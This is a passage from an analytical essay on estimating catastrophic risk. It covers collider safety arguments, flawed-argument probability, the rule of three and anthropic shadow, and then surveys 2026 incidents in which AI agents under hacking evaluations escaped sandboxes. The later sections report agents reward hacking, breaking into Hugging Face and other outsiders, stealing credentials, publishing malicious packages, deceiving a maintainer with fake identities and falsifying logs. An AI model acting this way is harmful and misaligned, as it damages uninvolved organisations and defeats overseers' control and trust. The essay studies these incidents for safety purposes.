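This argument doesn't depend on a theory of how a disaster would happen, but it does depend on natural collisions resembling artificial ones. An important difference is that a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may break up or pass straight through, while two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. Physicists had tried to account for this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where slow strangelets could drift into stars and blow them up. But a strangelet that decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second would never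 reach a star, and it might still last long enough to do damage at a collider. Jaffe and colleagues thought such possibilities contrived and did not treat the cosmic-ray limits as central to their case.

The same problem arose with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe. To deal with slow particles, they considered what would happen if the LHC made black holes that, contrary to theory, did not evaporate. Cosmic-ray collisions would have made such black holes too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any with an electric charge long ago. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth, but not through white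 dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Any that grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed these stars, which astronomers can still see.

Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC posed no conceivable danger, without putting a number on the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal critique, reports that team member Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It objects that such a number means little if the estimate itself has a much larger chance of being wrong.

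### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The public needs to know P(X), the probability of disaster whether or not the argument is sound:

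P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is one. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000001001

The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the calculation to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

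A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. One analysis of strangelets at RHIC took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

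A safety argument can be wrong even if its arithmetic is right, because it also needs an adequate theory and a model that applies the theory properly to the case at hand. The Bravo designers understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out a reaction. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. His theory did not include radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

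The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is much harder to estimate. The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

For colliders, there is a case for the bottom row. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a loophole in the cosmic-ray argument would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. Even if the argument were wrong about the Moon, the Earth would almost certainly survive. Ord and colleagues were less willing to assume this. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They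 thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

They argued that their formula does not make every activity look dangerous, even though no argument is certain to be sound. Nobody can name a way in which dropping a pencil, for example, would destroy the world, and not dropping it is just as likely to do so. Uncertainty can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

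Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the work on black holes at the LHC for using independent arguments. According to that work, black holes would evaporate; any that did not would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth and the Sun; and the survival of dense stars ruled out dangerous neutral ones. But adding arguments helps this much only if their flaws are unrelated, and the same is true of the safeguards in Ron Fouchier's influenza laboratory.

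### What AI developers cannot calculate

The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, whatever the details of the explosion. No known law sets a comparable limit on the harm an agent can do on a network. That harm depends on what the model can do, which accounts it can reach and how well strangers have secured their computers.

AI also lacks an equivalent of cosmic rays. Frontier models do not occur in nature, and each new one may have abilities that earlier models did not. A developer could argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, or that it runs on a machine without a network connection. These arguments are useful, but the first depends on tests of the model and the second on the quality of the equipment. OpenAI's sandbox, for example, failed to hold its agents in July 2026.

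*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on judging risks with very high stakes, treats the difference between AI and engineering as one of degree. Its main comparison is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. According to the essay, risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and cannot avoid this when doing nothing is itself a choice.

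This is a good reason not to ignore AI risk just because nobody can calculate it. Still, there is far less evidence about AI risk than there was about the shuttle or the collider. The shuttle engineers at least knew how the seals had performed on earlier flights, and the collider physicists had 10³¹ natural experiments.

The formula for flawed arguments also matters less for AI, because the probabilities people propose are seldom tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". Adding one in a million to 10% makes almost no difference, and if an estimate of 10% is wrong, the true figure could just as easily be lower. The main dispute about AI is whether the estimates mean anything, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

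### How much 2,000 safe tests can rule out

If nobody can calculate a risk, the record of past tests may still set a limit on it. Suppose each of n independent tests has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually ask which value of p would make such a record only 5% likely:

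(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With no events in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n.

Governments have carried out roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, and none has caused a worldwide catastrophe. The upper bound on the risk per test is therefore 3/2,000, or about 1 in 700. This bound is not an estimate of the risk, which could be zero.

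| True risk of catastrophe per test | Chance that 2,000 tests pass without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 1 in a million | 99.8% |

The record therefore rules out a risk of 1 in 100 per test, but it fits a risk of 1 in 10,000 almost as well as a risk of 1 in a million. Governments would have to carry out three million tests without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1 in a million. The cosmic-ray argument is powerful where it applies because, by the same rule, 10⁴⁷ safe collisions give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ per collision.

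The figure of 2,000 is also generous, because most of the tests took place underground, where they could not have ignited the air. Counting only the 543 atmospheric tests raises the bound to about 1 in 180.

The tests were also not independent in the way the rule requires. Whether nitrogen can sustain a reaction at a given temperature doesn't change from one test to the next. Once one bomb of a certain design has failed to ignite the air, testing a hundred more of the same design adds very little information, and it doesn't show what a bomb a thousand times larger would do.

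### Why unlike technologies cannot be pooled

The rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk, so analysts can't validly lower the bound by adding tests of other technologies. If they combined nuclear tests with rocket launches, aircraft trials and reactor experiments, they might reach 100,000 tests without a worldwide catastrophe and a bound of 3 in 100,000. But rocket tests provide no evidence about the risk from a contagious virus.

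Pooling test records from different technologies can greatly understate the risk of a new one. In a hypothetical example, engineers have tested 99 technologies 1,000 times each, and none of them is physically capable of worldwide harm. They have also tested a new technology ten times, with a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe in each test. There is a 60% chance that all ten tests pass safely. If they do, the pooled record shows 99,010 tests without a catastrophe, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000 on the chance of catastrophe per test. The new technology's true risk is more than 1,600 times higher. Its own ten tests give an upper bound of about 26%, which is too high to be informative but does not understate the risk.

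Pooling safety records across technologies makes sense only when the technologies share whatever kept the earlier tests safe. Rockets and aircraft carry a limited amount of fuel and cannot copy themselves, so the record of one is fairly good evidence about the other. The relevant record for a self-spreading hazard is much shorter and, if the 1977 influenza came from a vaccine trial, includes an accident that spread beyond the test.

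### When the worst case so far is a poor guide

A clean record is evidence about how often disasters happen. To judge how bad the next one could be, people often look at the worst so far, such as the deaths at Baikonur. This works badly when a few events account for most of the total harm. It works better for quantities like human height, where the tallest person in a large crowd is only slightly taller than the second tallest.

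A single nuclear accident can cause more damage than all the others combined. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 nuclear incidents and accidents since 1946, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused nearly 60% of their total financial damage. An average of the losses calculated in 2010 would have left out more than half of the damage on record a year later. Fukushima happened even though accidents costing over $20 million had become less frequent per operating reactor since the 1970s.

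Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an accident exceeds size x is

P(size > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest size counted, and a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more of the total in the largest events. In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), α = 0.4 corresponds to one event causing 60% of the damage. The table compares this case with a much lighter tail.

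| | α = 2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| How much rarer accidents become when the size is ten times larger | 100 times | 2.5 times |
| Typical (median) size of the next record, compared with the old one | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| Chance that the next record is more than ten times the old one | 1% | 40% |

With α at or below 1, the distribution has no finite average. In practice, the average of past losses never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new accident is large enough to change it. Real losses must have an upper limit, since a reactor holds a limited amount of fuel and the world a limited amount of property, but the record of past accidents does not show what that limit is.

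A larger accident is not necessarily imminent. If the pattern of accident sizes does not change, each accident is equally likely to be the largest, so the next has only a 1 in 175 chance of being larger than all 174 earlier ones. But the pattern may well have changed. Wheatley and colleagues found that it did soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The largest nuclear accidents may not follow the Pareto pattern. *Multiple Outlier Detection* treats them as "dragon kings", events too big to fit the distribution of the rest, and suggests that radiation releases above some threshold become runaway disasters. If so, even a heavy-tailed curve fitted to the smaller accidents would underestimate the worst ones. The small number of large accidents limits the statistical case, which mainly concerns power stations in routine use. AI accidents are too few and too recent for anyone to know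 whether their losses have a similar tail.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

A record can also show no disaster because one would have left no survivors or descendants to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of extinction.

Their model can be pictured with 1,000 planets like the Earth. On each there is a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of those. The other 500 have none. Observers therefore live on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took that frequency as the risk would estimate 9%, when the true figure is 50%. In general, if P is the probability of the event and Q the probability of surviving it, the true risk exceeds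 the apparent one by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

In the example, the overconfidence factor is 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q, the probability of surviving the disaster, approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record is no basis for confidence about events that nobody could survive. If they are right, the rule of three does not apply to atmospheric ignition, because anyone who looks back on 2,000 tests must find that the air did not burn, however likely ignition was.

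They made the same criticism of the collider reviews, which had cited the survival of the Earth and the solar system. The criticism is strongest against the argument about empty space, since a change in empty space would leave no observers in its path. It is weaker against the argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars, because people on Earth could survive the loss of a distant star and notice it.

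Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejected the argument. He agreed that, among survivors, past eruptions will be rarer than the true risk would suggest. But a long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and he showed that the two effects cancel. Suppose there have been n periods with k eruptions, and life survived them all. If the true risk per period is p and the chance of surviving each eruption is q, the probability of this history is

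[n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

Only qᵏ concerns survival, and its value does not depend on p. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a high estimate of the risk to a low one, and the best estimate of p is k/n, the frequency in the record.

To test the idea that survivors are in a special position, Thomas imagined a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a planet that doesn't face the same danger. Unlike a human, the Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had died out. Both now have the same geological records, so Thomas saw no reason for them to reach different conclusions. A person's evidence is what they have found, and it is no weaker because they could not have found something else.

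His case depends on treating one's own existence like any other piece of evidence. He acknowledged that philosophers disagree about this, but within the volcano model his calculation is the more convincing one because it uses everything the survivors know. If he is right, the collider reviewers were also not wrong to neglect survivorship. Ord and colleagues had cited that neglect as a real flaw in RHIC's safety case, one that went unnoticed for five years while the machine was running.

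The choice between these views does not always change the numbers much. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used a method meant to avoid survivorship bias to estimate how often empty space might change state. If such events were common, observers would probably find themselves on planets that had formed early, yet the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average wait is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas applied the rule of three directly to the 13.7 billion years that have passed without such an event, and calculated a minimum of 4.5 billion years.

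Survivorship can hide only disasters that leave no observers. If everyone survives, Q and the formula's factor are both 1, so there is no bias. Even if the formula counts individual people rather than whole species, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would make the apparent risk at most 10% too low, and billions of people would remember it. The absence of any such disaster from the record of nuclear tests is therefore evidence about that risk, within the limits of what 2,000 tests can show.

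## Incident reports from AI development

In 2026, AI agents under test entered the computers of several organisations that had no part in the tests. Nobody can calculate a limit on such harm, so these incidents are the most direct evidence of what an accident in AI development looks like. The harm spread much further than in the ten fatal accidents with aircraft, rockets and other machines, but was far less severe. The disclosures report stolen data and credentials but no injuries or deaths.

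The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Every test in the table measured models' hacking skill, and the testers had switched off safeguards that are present in the versions customers use.

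| Test | Outsiders affected | Damage found | Who noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal evaluation, July | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, owners of exposed accounts | Stolen credentials, private code and datasets | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI later shut down the models |
| Claude Opus 4.7, partner's evaluation | One company | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of company data | Anthropic, in a later review | The runs finished without anyone intervening |
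| Claude Mythos 5, partner's evaluation | Owners of 15 systems, including a security company | Malicious code ran, and the security company lost credentials | Anthropic, in a later review | A software registry removed the code after about an hour |
| Anthropic research model, partner's evaluation | One company | Intrusion into an online application | Anthropic, in a later review | The model stopped by itself |
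| AISI, evaluation of seven models, July | Users of the code-sharing site GitHub, other internet services | No lasting harm found | AISI's security monitoring | AISI stopped the tests within about an hour |
| OpenAI model, partner's evaluation | Owner of one website | Intrusion and use of the site's credentials | The testing partner | The partner paused the tests |

Not all of these are strictly development accidents. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 when it published its report, and a version of that model was involved in two of the cases. As at Chernobyl, the staff were testing something that was also in routine use. The Hugging Face intrusion is a clearer example of a development accident, because most of the activity came from a model that no customer had used.

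### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents went there while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent attacks a practice target and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. 198 of them had never been solved by any model OpenAI tested, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among these. Agents that could not succeed as intended looked for another way to get credit, a common failure that AI researchers call reward hacking. The main model was especially likely to keep going because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*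 (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of three outside investigators.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them began to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

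Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They were reluctant to submit it because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR understood that OpenAI had never set up this check, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, hundreds of agents broke into another company to study a check that did not exist. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that the agents were looking for ready-made solutions, and they did take benchmark data.

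The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they gained administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. By Monday 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code storage and staff messaging system.

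They used this access to download four private collections of source code and a 731-megabyte private file belonging to another hacking benchmark, CyberGym. They also edited some of Hugging Face's private code and submitted the change for approval, but it never entered a product.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later company timeline that limits the customer content accessed to five datasets, apparently connected with the two benchmarks. The only customer records the agents read concerned search queries.

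The finding about public models matters because developers in many countries download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines, so a tampered model could have spread the intrusion to all of them.

The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They used 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, which they had found exposed online. They took over a customer's workspace at Modal and worked from there, though Modal said its own platform remained secure. They also stored stolen material in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no evidence of damage there beyond the use of the account.

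### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses AI to pick out suspicious events. Its staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

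OpenAI took longer, although it had received several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet and write to Hugging Face with other people's credentials. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in a hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
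| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out an internal service, and staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
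| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI took nine days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face server to work out that its own agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July concerned a different unreleased model, which had broken into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored passwords and keys. Without that second incident, OpenAI might have taken longer.

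On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account in its own investigation. This match is the best evidence that the two companies were describing the same event, because each had gathered its evidence separately.

By then the attack had been over for a week. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face also removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model.

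The agents seem to have worked from OpenAI's computers throughout, sending instructions to machines elsewhere. The Morris worm, by contrast, spread by copying itself from one machine to the next. An agent that depends on its developer's hardware can act only until its run ends or somebody stops it, so OpenAI could have stopped the attack at any time if it had known about it.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

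OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, but the earliest dated back to April.

All three happened in tests by Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were connected to the internet.

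The most serious damage came from Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise, and its name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude could not reach the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's working data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it kept going.

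Claude Mythos 5 harmed real organisations unknown to it while attacking a fictional target. It published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code, under a name chosen as one the target would probably look for. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

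Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it could access was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's online application. It stopped when it worked out that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

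Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Unlike victims of an aircraft crash, victims of a small intrusion may never find out that it happened.

OpenAI had the same problem with the same contractor, Irregular. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of an invented target. This test was also connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

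Anthropic later extended its search, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a final total of four cases, all from one partner's evaluations. The outlet therefore attributes the problem to the companies that supply tests. A contractor that serves several developers can pass one mistake on to all of them.

### The British test

On 4 August two testing organisations, Irregular and AISI, disclosed further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, had given seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and run it 122 times. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools.

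In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

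The zero count for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if all five carried the same risk, that risk could be as high as about 7% per run by the rule of three.

In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment.

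Ending a run did not remove everything that could help later agents do harm. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also picked up a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, more because people were alert than because of technical barriers.

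### Why there is no general accident rate

Anthropic's July review is the only one of these disclosures with a large number of runs behind it. Six affected runs out of 141,006 give a rate of

6 ÷ 141,006 × 100,000 ≈ 4.3 per 100,000 runs

or about one run in 23,500. It would be a mistake to treat this as the chance that an AI system under development harms an outsider, because the rate changes enormously with the choice of tests.

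| Search | Events found | Searched | Events per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, July | 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, later | 4 cases | 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| AISI, July | 10 runs | 122 runs | 8,200 |

Anthropic's later search found only one more case than the first, but its rate per transcript is about 2,600 times lower than the July rate of incidents per run, mostly because it added records in which little could go wrong. A transcript may also be a smaller unit than a run. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher than Anthropic's rate of 4.3 because all of AISI's agents had internet access and a difficult hacking task.

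The July figure also depends on how many runs had a live connection, because a model in a properly sealed test could not have broken into anything outside it. Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had one, but if some did not, the rate among those that did must be higher than 4.3 per 100,000.

The six runs were also not independent. Four of them repeated one exercise with the same company name, so a different name might have cut the total to two. The agents at OpenAI were even less independent, because they passed each other credentials and instructions. Hundreds of agents could act on one agent's discovery within hours, so it makes little sense to count the 700 attackers as 700 separate accidents.

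Runs also differ in how much harm they do. The one Mythos 5 run that published the package reached 15 systems, while the Opus 4.7 runs all reached the same company. Even if few runs cause harm, a single run could affect many strangers if the agent's code gets into a channel from which they install software.

### Comparison with the fatal accidents

Everyone killed in the ten fatal accidents was an insider or a neighbour, but nearly all the known victims of the AI incidents were outsiders. OpenAI's own computers were also harmed, but its staff were in no physical danger.

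The harm reached places far from the test sites. Hugging Face, an American company, lost credentials from machines in four cloud regions. A test by a British institute led to attempts to deceive users of an American website. Most of the other victims remain anonymous, so the number of countries affected is unknown.

The damage was small compared with even one death. It consisted mostly of stolen information and the work of replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. It probably helped that the agents were looking for flags and clues about scoring and had nothing to gain from destroying data or disrupting a service.

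Agents can also disrupt a service without meaning to, however. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July was a side effect of heavy use by agents that depended on the service. It lasted about a day and affected a system that OpenAI used for research, not one that served customers. The same kind of overload could be dangerous at an organisation that treats patients or controls equipment, and the agents did not choose their targets by how much harm an interruption would do.

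Selection biases both sides of the comparison. The ten accidents were chosen because they killed people close to the test, and the AI cases became public largely because they affected outsiders. OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish an account of the July outage if the agents had never left its network. The known cases are good evidence that AI tests can harm outsiders, but they do not show what share of the harm from AI tests falls on outsiders.

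### Bad test design or an early warning

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had instructions to attack and had been told, wrongly, that nothing they could reach was real. They broke in through basic weaknesses in the victims' security. If that is right, the remedy is ordinary engineering, such as disconnecting the test machines, monitoring runs live and telling the model which targets are off limits.

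OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the test conditions mattered a great deal. When the models had the instructions and software that accompany them in OpenAI's products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI produced these results itself and calls some of them preliminary.

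The evidence is only partly reassuring about development. Rocket operators add protection for a test flight by clearing the area and fitting an abort system, whereas the AI testers removed safeguards to see what the models could do and relied on the sandbox to contain them. An AI system can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders before release than after it.

Misconfiguration explains the Hugging Face case less well. OpenAI's sandbox had working controls, and the agents got past them. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the service the agents had misused, but the agents regained internet access within about a day of the evaluations resuming. Training had also encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often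 during one training run that contributed to the main model.

False beliefs about the test do not explain all the misbehaviour either. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising its target was real, and METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their task. At AISI, some instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

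The agents at OpenAI were trying to get credit for assigned tasks, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. None of these incidents amounts to a model pursuing a hidden goal of its own. Some agents held back. One refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, according to a passage that readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* discussed on the forum LessWrong.

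*What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, argues that the first two disclosures, which came within nine days, do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The British case adds a third organisation, though it used the same companies' models and the same kind of test. All of these incidents came from hacking exercises, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would attack outsiders while writing ordinary software.

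The evidence best supports a combination of the two readings. The agents in Irregular's exercises reached the internet because of mistakes in setting up the tests, and better tests should prevent many repeats. But AISI connected its agents on purpose, and the agents at OpenAI broke through working controls. The persistence behind the attacks came from the models, and developers are training for it because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. A developer that relies on fixing each mistake after an accident has to fix them faster than its models learn to find new ones.

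Severity may also depend on who the victim thinks is responsible. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew it came from a test. Schneier writes that if the model had belonged to a Chinese company, the incident would be "an international crisis."

### Who supplies the evidence

The public learned of these incidents mainly from developers and testers, who hold most of the records. For more than a month after OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders had little information beyond the two companies' statements. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach had found no published results from OpenAI's technical investigation or the outside review by 16 August. Both sets of results came out on 26 August.

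The outside review was narrow. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They looked at the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not include the extent of the damage at Hugging Face, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the accuracy of OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before it came out.

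OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing for the analysis. The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

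Several readers in the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* discussion objected that a review on such terms was not independent. They also pointed out that the investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts. A version of GPT-5.6 had taken part in the attack, and in one case GPT-5.6 failed to make clear in its review that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had little choice but to use AI, since three people could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days.

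Some of the records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the examples it saw were small tests. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

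Hugging Face's account is the most useful check on OpenAI's, because Hugging Face investigated the intrusion before it knew who was behind it and had no reason to protect the attacker. It did have a reason to reassure its customers. Its first statement mentioned several credentials and some internal datasets, while OpenAI's report six weeks later listed private code, access to Hugging Face's network and dozens of keys for other companies' services. The first public account of an intrusion can seriously understate it, even when the company honestly reports what it knows at the time.

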